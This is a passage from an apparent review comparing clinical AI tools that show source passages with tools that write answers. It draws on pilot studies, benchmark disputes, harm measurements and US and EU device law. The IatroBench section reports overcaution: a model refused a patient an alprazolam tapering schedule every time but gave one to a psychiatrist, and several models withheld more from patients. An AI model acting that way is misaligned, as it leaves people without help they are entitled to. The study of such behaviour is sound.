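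Measuring how often these clinicians opened a cited source before acting would test the premise directly. OpenEvidence presumably records clicks on its links, and publishing the click rates by specialty and type of question would be more informative than another survey.

### A record-linked assistant in Brussels

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a pilot with a few users at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs inside the patient record and uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model on the hospital's own server. It draws on the patient's data and documents, hospital procedures and a selection of PubMed. Each answer has a collapsed list of sources below it. Links open external documents in a window within the record, so a doctor can check them without changing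 programs.

Over one month, 28 senior physicians in nine specialties held 482 conversations with it. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. Griot and colleagues sorted the conversations by their opening message:

| Purpose | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Summarising the record | 29.5% |
| Retrieving specific information | 29.2% |
| Suggesting possible diagnoses | 25.1% |
| Drafting notes | 15.1% |

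Retrieval, the purpose closest to finding passages, included requests for earlier test results, family history and drug doses, but the assistant wrote the answers to these requests too.

Physicians could rate each answer and give a reason. They rated 47 of 815 (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. A missing rating could mean that the physician checked the answer and found it correct, thought it looked good enough, or didn't read it closely. Griot and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the extra clicks also kept physicians from rating answers. The low rate is therefore little help in estimating how many errors there were.

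Omission was the most common reason physicians gave for a negative rating, accounting for 6 of the 16 negative ratings with a stated reason. Only one was for fabrication, and that physician added that the statement was true but not in the notes. The physicians probably noticed omissions because they were senior and knew their patients, so these ratings don't necessarily contradict the claim that readers cannot see what a tool leaves out. One pointed out that a patient's tumour marker had been measured every three months for a long time, and another identified the family doctor whom the assistant had missed. A resident looking up an unfamiliar guideline has no such knowledge to check the answer against.

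One comment shows careful checking. The assistant had described an eye operation as a recession and a resection of the same muscle. The physician replied with the wording of the surgical letter, in which the two procedures were on different muscles. The physician still rated the answer thumbs up, so a count of ratings alone would have recorded it as a success. A tool that quoted the line from the letter would not have made the mistake.

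Another physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology. The hospital's software had failed to index some pathology results, leaving a gap in the corpus. Other users saw no notice of this on the screen, so they could have mistaken missing results for normal ones.

After the pilot, the hospital made the assistant available to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations. The volume of feedback fell, as did the number of questions per conversation, from about 1.7 in the pilot to about 1.4. Users may have learned to ask better questions, or they may have stopped following up on answers they would once have queried. Only a record of what they opened could distinguish the two.

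Usefulness ratings are more common than records of whether clinicians check what they are shown, perhaps because they are easier to collect. Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026) covers ClinicalKey AI, which 56 clinicians at four sites are testing with patient charts. The early evaluations measured how useful clinicians thought it was.

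### The time it would take to check everything

Clinicians might not check references partly because of the time it takes. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's claim that it answered more than 42 million questions in one month. With about 700,000 monthly users, that is roughly 60 questions each, or three every working day. In the audit by Lotan and colleagues, each answer had about 33 references. At a minute per reference, a clinician would need about 33 hours a month to open them all, or about an hour to open only the most important one for each answer.

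Checking one source per answer would take clinicians an hour a month, which is reasonable to ask. They would still miss a fault in any source they didn't check. In Ding and colleagues' study, members of the public rarely looked at even one source, but clinicians have more at stake and may check more often.

A passage-finding tool makes checking easier by showing the text from the start. A doctor can read five lines in less time than it takes to open one link. This is the strongest argument that the tool has an advantage under the third premise, but it holds only when the output is short. A search of a long patient record can return many times more text than a few lines from a ward guideline.

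### What carries over to passages

Few if any trials have tested tools that show clinicians only passages, so their effect has to be inferred from trials of tools that give advice. The danger in those trials came from a proposed answer, a diagnosis for the physicians in Pakistan and a rating for the radiologists. If a tool shows only lines from the notes for a question like "Does this patient's record suggest heart failure?", the doctor still has to make the judgment, so a wrong line should have a smaller effect than the wrong advice did in those trials.

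For treatment questions, there is little difference between showing evidence and giving advice. A guideline line such as "start at 1 to 3 mg an hour" is an instruction. If the tool has taken it from the wrong guideline, a doctor could well accept it more readily than the same words from a chatbot, because it comes from a hospital. A third of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence concern treatment.

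Errors were also much more common in the trials than they would be in a good passage-finding tool. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's recommendations were deliberately wrong, and in the mammography experiment, 30% were wrong after the first ten. Rare errors do less total harm, but each one may be more likely to go unnoticed, because a doctor who has seen fifty sound passages has little reason to doubt the next. Participants who meet several bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, so clinicians may accept an occasional mistake more often than the trials suggest.

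The inertia in the Kenyan clinics probably carries over to search tools. A search tool answers the question the doctor asks, which usually assumes a plan. With the ten-line guideline used earlier, a doctor who has decided to give fluids might ask when to give them. The tool could return "Give IV fluids if the patient is dehydrated" without the next line, which forbids them when there are signs of fluid overload. The doctor reads the passage, finds the plan confirmed and carries on. A tool that gave advice based on the patient's notes might have flagged the overload. The Kenyan tool reduced a risk in 118 encounters, while its harmful advice reached the notes in 67. A tool limited to quoting guidelines loses some of that benefit.

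In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a tool slightly worse than the doctor's own search stopped helping once the doctor accepted about 58% of its failures. The same share of harmful advice reached the Kenyan notes, though the match is a coincidence and some of those errors were already in the notes. Still, the comparison shows that acceptance rates seen in practice are high enough to cancel the benefit of a mediocre search tool.

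An experiment could replace much of this inference at modest cost. Researchers would give doctors a set of ward questions and randomly assign them to see passages alone, a written answer with citations, or the hospital intranet. A few questions in each set would come with a misleading source, such as a line without its condition or a guideline from another hospital. The software would log whether each doctor opened the full document, and researchers could also use these logs to check whether a highlighted passage makes readers skip the text around it. To detect a fall from 58% to 40% in how often doctors accept misleading sources, each group would need to answer about 120 questions that contain one. At four per doctor, that is 30 doctors in each group, or somewhat more because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

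## Comparisons with systems that write answers

The claim that finding passages is less risky than writing answers depends as much on the quality of the written answers as on the quality of the passages. In 2024 general-purpose chatbots answered clinical questions badly. By 2026 researchers were arguing over whether the chatbots had become better than the products built for doctors.

### The starting point in 2024

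*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on 50 questions and had nine physicians rate the answers. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of the questions, and OpenEvidence to 24%. ChatRWD, which runs a new analysis of patient records instead of searching the literature, did so for 58%. Two-thirds of the paper's authors worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, and the physicians could tell which system had written each answer.

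Those models are long out of date, but one result still applies to any tool that depends on published text. OpenEvidence gave a relevant, evidence-based answer to 10 of the 27 questions that had an obvious match in the literature, and to 2 of the 23 that had none. A search for passages has the same limit, because it can return only studies that exist.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

On 12 June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the answer-writing version of the UpToDate reference work. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes the three sets of questions. The first had 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA. The second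 had 500 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of open-ended health advice, and AI models scored the answers. The third had 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT.

The general models led on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini got 97.4% of the exam questions right, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. It also reports HealthBench scores of 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini and 77.0% for Claude, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

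Three of twelve physicians rated each answer to the physicians' own questions for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. OpenEvidence only tied with the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, an extra comparator.

### The companies' objections

Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors calling for a retraction and a public apology. Its main technical complaint was data contamination, meaning that the general models' training data probably included the test questions and answers. This is a fair complaint about MedQA, whose answers are public, and the journal's own reviewers had raised it. HealthBench is public too. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, added that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance". OpenAI's model did score highest on HealthBench,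 which OpenAI created, but its competitors' models, Gemini and Claude, also beat OpenEvidence there by more than 14 points.

Contamination cannot explain the result on the NYU questions, which were never public. Oermann's team added them in response to the reviewers, and two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found them the most compelling part of the study. But the set contains only 100 questions from one institution, and nobody else can repeat the test because the researchers released only the scoring rubric and some samples. UpToDate objected to the limited sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. Ghassemi thought physicians' overall impressions would favour the general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

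OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing in-house product, and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required. The allegation is a reason to read the study carefully, but it does not show a mistake in the physicians' ratings.

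### The opposite ranking on OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached a second group of researchers about another comparison. Less than two weeks later, they released *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The comparison used Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June.

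The raters were 149 physicians in 36 states, each judging questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, with the systems' names hidden, and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The win difference is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost, in percentage points:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
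|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence won between 38% and 45% of its accuracy comparisons with each rival. Those figures and the 24.7-point margin imply that it lost about 17% and that physicians rated the answers about equal in the remaining 42%. OpenEvidence had a clear lead, but physicians rated the rival's answer at least as good in most comparisons.

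OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among raters without one. The researchers have no affiliation with the company and fixed their analysis in advance, although one of them, Anupam Jena, was the corresponding author of the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's use.

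OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality. But in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they presumably judged source quality by phrases such as "guidelines recommend". The median comparison took 127 seconds, too little time to check two long answers against anything. The ratings show which answers specialists found convincing. A smaller group who did see citations gave similar ratings, but they had no more reason to open the citations than a doctor on a shift does.

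### Why the two rankings differ

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 100, put to NYU's internal GPT | 620, put to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Specialty matched to question | Not as far as is known | Yes |
| Method | Each answer scored alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers compared side by side |
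| How researchers obtained OpenEvidence's answers | Typed in each question by hand | Through a programming interface |

Each set of questions came from people who had already chosen one kind of tool, and that kind ranked higher on their questions. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, whereas those in the OpenEvidence set were far longer.

The source of the questions cannot fully explain the different results, because both studies also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench when AI graders applied a rubric, but physicians in Feng's study who compared pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence by 14.1 points on accuracy. A rubric lists in advance what an answer should contain, so an answer written for doctors may lose marks for omitting advice that a doctor doesn't need. Newer general models cannot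 explain the reversal either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than OpenEvidence in one study and worse in the other.

Answer length also affected the votes. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and each of the four systems won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Some physicians were probably counting thoroughness as accuracy.

Typing the questions in by hand may have lowered OpenEvidence's results in the NYU study. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested some medical products both by hand and through a programming interface. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand, although the two sets of tests were run on different dates.

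The best systems of both kinds therefore seem close enough in quality for the choice of questions and scoring method to decide the order.

### How often a written answer could do serious harm

Feng's physicians only chose the better of two answers, which does not establish that either is safe. Wu's team measured potential harm with a benchmark called NOHARM, which contains 100 real cases in which a generalist had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture, by how their benefits compared with their harms. A program could then score any plan by the harmful actions it included and the necessary actions it left out.

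Acting directly on the advice of OpenEvidence or the three other medical products tested could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. The range for 20 general models was 8.9% to 24.6%. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing in every case would have risked severe harm in 37%. These figures measure the potential harm from following the advice, not actual injuries to patients. The comparison does not include UpToDate's Expert AI because its owner had not provided access.

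Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. This weakens the case for tools that return passages, whose main advantage is that they cannot invent or overstate anything. If a product's advice risked severe harm in 5% of cases, and omissions caused 80% of those, removing every wrong recommendation would still leave a risk in about 4% of cases. To be much safer than these products, a passage-finding tool would have to help doctors overlook less, and Wu and colleagues did not test one.

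### What poor evidence does to a written answer

The text a search supplies strongly affects the answer a model writes from it. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on them. The table gives averages across the models.

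| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's short explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Passages from one search of Radiopaedia | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from repeated searches of Radiopaedia | 78.1% | 10.3% |

The distracting sentence raised high-risk errors from about 5 in 200 questions to about 7. Replacing the clinician's explanation with ordinary search results raised them to about 19. The clinician knew the right answer when writing the explanation, so 94.1% is a ceiling that no real search would reach. The models were clearly able to use good evidence, but search seldom provided it.

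A product could not rely on the models' confidence to warn users. Wind's team measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. Without evidence, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Adding the distracting sentence raised confidence in the high-risk errors from 85.4% to 88.3%.

Models will also accept absurd evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took reports of real trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, a different medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They asked nine models whether the outcome was higher, lower or the same with that treatment, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. The models mostly answered as though the altered trials were genuine. One model's response noted that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment, but another's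 suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, absorbable material. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, every model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the altered trials than for the originals.

A doctor who read a passage recommending mustard gas would reject it at once, and this is the strongest version of the argument for showing the source. But the test is harsher on the models than ordinary use would be. The models were asked what the supplied studies showed, so following the studies was a defensible reading of the task, and several of the models were small. Swapping one real medicine for another is closer to a plausible fault in a corpus, such as a mislabelled table, and a doctor working outside their specialty might miss it as easily as a model would.

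Disagreement between genuine sources is more common than absurd claims. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that when six open-weight models were given a correct document and a contradictory one, reversing the order of the documents changed the models' answers and confidence. It concludes that tests using only helpful documents are not enough. Order may sway a doctor too, but a doctor who sees both passages at least knows that they disagree.

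Better design may reduce this problem for written answers. In *CLEAR* (2026), a model drafts separate answers from memory, local documents and a new search, then resolves conflicts between them before replying. This method produced substantial gains in several settings and stayed competitive where simpler methods already did well.

Search can also return sound research that does not settle the question. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested whether systems could label health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by the evidence. They scored the labels by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Language models that gave only a label scored 0.33 with no evidence, 0.34 with passages from PubMed and 0.65 with the reference evidence for each claim.

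The average for PubMed combines opposite effects. On questions drawn from research abstracts, the passages raised the score from 0.12 to 0.50. On a large set of public-health claims, they lowered it from 0.26 to 0.22. Checking such a claim may require a guideline or a news report, and an abstract on a related subject can look relevant without being evidence for or against the claim. When the researchers knew which paper a claim came from, the search returned that paper in its first ten results only 22% of the time.

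If a passage-finding tool returned an off-topic abstract, a reader who knew enough to recognise the mismatch would at least avoid a written answer that the evidence doesn't support.

### What it costs to withhold an answer

A tool that shows only passages leaves the doctor to combine them. For a patient with acute kidney injury, diabetes and heart failure, the relevant passages may come from three guidelines that give conflicting advice about fluids. Unlike a list of extracts, a written answer can explain the conflict and propose a plan.

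A randomised study by the NOHARM researchers gives some idea of what doctors lose without written answers. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases. They used conventional resources without AI for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and any tool they liked for the rest. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gains were modest, partly because physicians often left out good recommendations from the model. Even with AI, the physicians scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

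Doctors using conventional resources have to read the evidence themselves, much as they would with a passage-finding tool, but a good tool would find the text faster and perhaps more completely. The study therefore probably overstates what a hospital would lose by choosing such a tool over a system that writes answers. It also assessed written plans, which a doctor might revise on seeing the patient.

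A model's caution can harm patients directly when they are the ones asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios in which that caution conflicts with what the person needs. In one, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug and the next appointment is six weeks away.

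Claude Opus declined all five times to give this patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient, it gave a schedule all five times. Across 22 such pairs of questions, all five models that Gringras could compare withheld more from patients. The average gap, on a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission, was 0.38 points by one scoring method and 0.22 by another.

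Gringras chose scenarios that would provoke this behaviour, so the gap does not measure how often it happens. The paired questions also differed in wording and in some clinical details. A refusal is different from a list of passages, too. A tool that quoted the *Ashton Manual*, a free guide for people coming off these drugs, would have told the patient more than the refusals did, because the manual covers gradual reduction. But the quotations would not have answered the patient's question, which was how to cope with only ten days' supply.

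Getting an answer from a language model does not guarantee a benefit. Gringras cites a randomised trial in which people who used language models did no better than a control group, although the models identified 94.9% of the conditions when tested alone.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares patient outcomes between tools that show only passages and tools that write answers, and hardly any research links either kind of tool to outcomes. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of that product up to January 2026. They reported no fabricated citations but found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. The product often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them.

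Rodman, who studies and regularly uses these systems, uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A tool that finds passages is likewise better suited to look-ups, because a guideline usually states the dose, while a second opinion on a difficult case usually isn't written down anywhere.

Oermann and Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, disagreed over the *Nature Medicine* study, but both want research on what happens to patients. Oermann suggested to Palmer that researchers track the patients of doctors with and without access to language models. Nadler proposed comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happen to have adopted different tools. Either design could include hospitals that show doctors only passages, if enough hospitals do so.

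## How medical device law treats search and advice

Lawmakers have had to set rules for these tools without good evidence of how the tools affect patients. In 2016, the US Congress wrote a version of the low-risk argument into law by exempting some software from regulation as a medical device if a professional can check the reasons behind its recommendations. European device law has no such exemption. Whether software counts as a medical device there depends mostly on what the manufacturer intends it to do, and whether it does this for individual patients.

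The maker of a medical device generally has to produce evidence that the device is safe and works as claimed. If a search tool falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, its maker can sell it without showing a device regulator how often it misses a relevant passage.

### The four American criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act takes a software function out of the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The wording, which the US government publishes on govinfo, its website for official documents, is about the maker's intentions. In plain terms, the maker must intend the software:

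1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as published studies and guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

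A tool that searches text usually meets the first two criteria. The FDA treats a single potassium result in a record as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The third criterion limits the exemption to tools for professionals, so the same software becomes a device if its maker offers the recommendations to patients.

The fourth criterion is a legal test based on the premise that a professional reads the evidence and decides. To pass it, a maker must give professionals the means to check and must not intend them to rely on the software. The test does not require that professionals actually check.

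Congress also let the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation. The agency must first find that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgement, whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output, and who will use it and where. These factors resemble the earlier formula for expected harm, but that formula uses the share of errors that readers actually miss, while the FDA has to consider only whether readers had a reasonable opportunity to catch them.

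### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance explains how the agency interprets the criteria, but it does not bind companies or the agency. The FDA replaced the 2022 edition on 6 January 2026 and issued a lightly corrected version on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 edition with the corrected 2026 edition.

| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
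|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores for a patient | Fail the third criterion | The FDA tolerates some, such as a long-term risk of heart disease |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth |
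| Automation bias | More likely when software gives one answer instead of a list | Same definition, without the warning about single answers |
| Explaining the basis | Describe the inputs, method, data and testing in plain language | Also avoid information overload and put the most decision-relevant information first |

The FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation is an enforcement decision. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start regulating it again without a change to the statute. One of the FDA's examples of such software is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would regulate that program if it also analysed laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. It would also regulate a program that predicted a cardiovascular event within the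 next 24 hours.

This change is reasonable in that, if only one treatment is right, a developer who had to show a list would have to pad it with worse ones. But the developer decides whether only one option is appropriate, and the danger arises when the software is wrong about that. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. The mammography experiment, in which most radiologists followed a wrong suggested rating, fits that reasoning.

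The agency still describes automation bias as causing errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. With a tool that finds passages, the fourth criterion does little to prevent errors of omission, because a doctor can review the basis only for what the tool shows.

The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. This rule could apply to a guideline tool that its maker promotes for hypertensive emergencies or dangerously high potassium, subjects on which ward doctors need answers quickly. The FDA's own examples, such as sepsis alarms and software that directs stroke treatment, all analyse a particular patient, so the rule may not apply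 to a tool that only looks up a protocol. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical" and that its overall approach to such decisions is unchanged. The subtitle of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental.

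### Where American law puts a tool that shows references

The simplest reference tools are not medical devices. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes electronic copies of textbooks and journal articles with "generic text search capabilities", because their makers intend them for reference and not for assessing a specific patient. Keyword search over a hospital's guidelines fits this description well. A language model that selects the lines answering a question does more than generic text search, though its output is still a copy of the reference text.

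The same list includes software that matches patient details, such as a diagnosis or an allergy, to practice guidelines or related papers. This software isn't a device as long as the professional can review the basis for its recommendations and does not rely primarily on them. A tool that printed guideline lines beside a patient's record would probably not be a device, because those lines are the basis.

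Software that displays patient records much as a paper chart would has its own exemption, which does not cover software meant to interpret or analyse records in order to diagnose or treat. A program that fetched the latest clinic letter would be exempt, but one that searched years of notes for evidence of a suspected diagnosis, as in the study by Ahsan and colleagues, would probably have to meet the four criteria instead.

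In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on what its user can learn about the source studies. Both programs analyse published studies to rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out which ones best match the patient. The depression program is a device, because its user can't get the full reports and isn't told which studies fit the patient best.

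A tool that shows a quotation but gives no way to open the document could therefore fail the test, even if the quotation is exact. If a tool quotes a paywalled journal the hospital doesn't subscribe to, a doctor can read the extract but not the methods or the exclusions. The FDA's examples suggest that this would count against a tool that bases recommendations on the article.

Omissions get less attention in the guidance. The FDA recommends that a tool alert the professional when expected information is missing from the patient's record, and that its inputs not omit anything material. It sets no threshold for recall, so a tool that met every recommendation could still overlook a line in the guideline. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. The FDA does mention AI as one of several methods that a developer might describe to users, but a search program can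 omit text for reasons that a general description would not reveal.

### Simple search in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states are represented, explains how to apply this in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), better known as MDCG 2019-11. The group revised the guidance in June 2025.

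Software with a medical purpose is a device if it does more with data than store, archive, communicate or search it in a simple way, and if it acts for the benefit of individual patients. These two conditions matter most for a search tool.

Simple search means retrieving records or information, as a library catalogue does. In a May 2025 draft of the revision, the MDCG adds that search does not count as simple if it contributes to a medical purpose, and gives search by natural language processing as an example. Drafts can change, but the addition fits the rest of the guidance, in which the purpose matters more than the technique. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of the final version, likewise says that identical software can be a device or not depending on what its maker claims for it.

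A language model that picks lines from a guideline probably does more than simple search, but it may still fall outside device law because the MDCG excludes software that only provides scientific literature or generic treatment pathways not directed to individual patients. A tool that answers "Which blood tests are essential in acute kidney injury?" from a guideline fits that exclusion. If the tool also uses one patient's results to suggest treatment, it is decision support software, which the MDCG treats as a device.

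Searching patient records is riskier under device law too. The group's examples of likely devices include software that searches medical images for findings that support a clinical hypothesis. Searching a particular patient's notes for signs of heart failure is much the same activity with text.

Low risk does not exempt a tool from device law in the EU. The MDCG states that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for whether software is a device. Letting the professional see the source, which is central to the American exemption, does not exempt a tool either. The two systems differ most on a tool that uses a patient's record to choose lines from a guideline, which is probably a device in the EU but probably not in the United States. Particular cases can still be argued, and Fimea's *Software*, a page from the Finnish regulator, describes case-by-case assessment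 by the manufacturer as almost always necessary.

### Rule 11 and the class of a device

Under European law, risk first matters at the next step, when the manufacturer determines the device's class. The classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body has its own provisions, and all other software is class I.

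Read literally, this would put a great deal of software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious illness can kill. The MDCG softens it with an illustrative table that also considers how much the information contributes to the decision. For a patient in a critical condition, the classes are:

| What the software's information does | Class |
|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III |
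| Drives the management of the patient | IIb |
| Informs the management of the patient | IIa |

This table is the part of EU device law closest to the low-risk argument. The manufacturer of a tool that shows evidence and leaves the decision to a doctor can claim that the tool informs the decision, which would put it two classes below a tool that makes the diagnosis. The MDCG puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for certain cancer patients in class IIa on this basis. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must still assess the manufacturer's work before a class IIa device goes on sale. Class I software usually doesn't need this assessment, but OpenRegulatory describes that class as a small residual category.

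### When the AI Act makes medical software high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its definition of an AI system, which MDCG (2025) repeats in guidance on how the two laws interact, covers software that infers from its input how to generate content or recommendations. A language model that selects passages seems to fit this definition.

Under Article 6 of the Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Medical software in class IIa or above is therefore normally high-risk, even if its task is modest. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including sorting emergency patients by urgency.

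Article 6 of the EU AI Act has an exception for AI that performs only a preparatory task for an assessment and poses no significant risk of harm. The exception applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a device that needs a notified body cannot use it, even if the device only finds passages for a doctor to read, which seems to be a preparatory task. Even for the listed uses, the exception excludes systems that profile people, and profiling can include automated evaluation of someone's health.

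Requirements for high-risk systems include documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. This is stricter than the American criterion on one point, because it addresses the risk that a person may still over-rely on the system with the evidence in front of them.

### The 2026 amendments

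As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. Smart AI Trends (2026), an anonymous blog, reports that a deal on 7 May 2026 settled on August 2028. A blog is weak evidence for a legal deadline, but the date matches the Commission's proposal, and neither date has passed.

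*EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in June that the Act's requirements would apply in addition to those in device law. A separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, would amend the device regulations and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act with far fewer direct duties. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) noted the Commission's call for evidence on those amendments in February. Unless legislators adopt the proposal, a manufacturer has to plan for both Rule 11 and the AI Act.

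### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK in April 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* cites a 28 April report in HIStalk, a health technology site. In a notice reproduced on a Spanish-language page titled *OpenEvidence*, the company attributes the withdrawal to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about the treatment of AI systems and names the AI Act "among other rules".

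In the notice, the company does not mention a ban or order from a regulator, or make clear which rule was the obstacle. The AI Act's duties for medical devices were more than a year away at the time, while the Medical Device Regulation had applied since 2021. Under that regulation, a product that answers doctors' treatment questions could be a reference work or a class IIa device, depending on the claims made for it and whether doctors enter patient details. Device law may therefore have been the more immediate problem. The screen that users saw also invited them to "make their voice heard", so it served as lobbying as well as an explanation.

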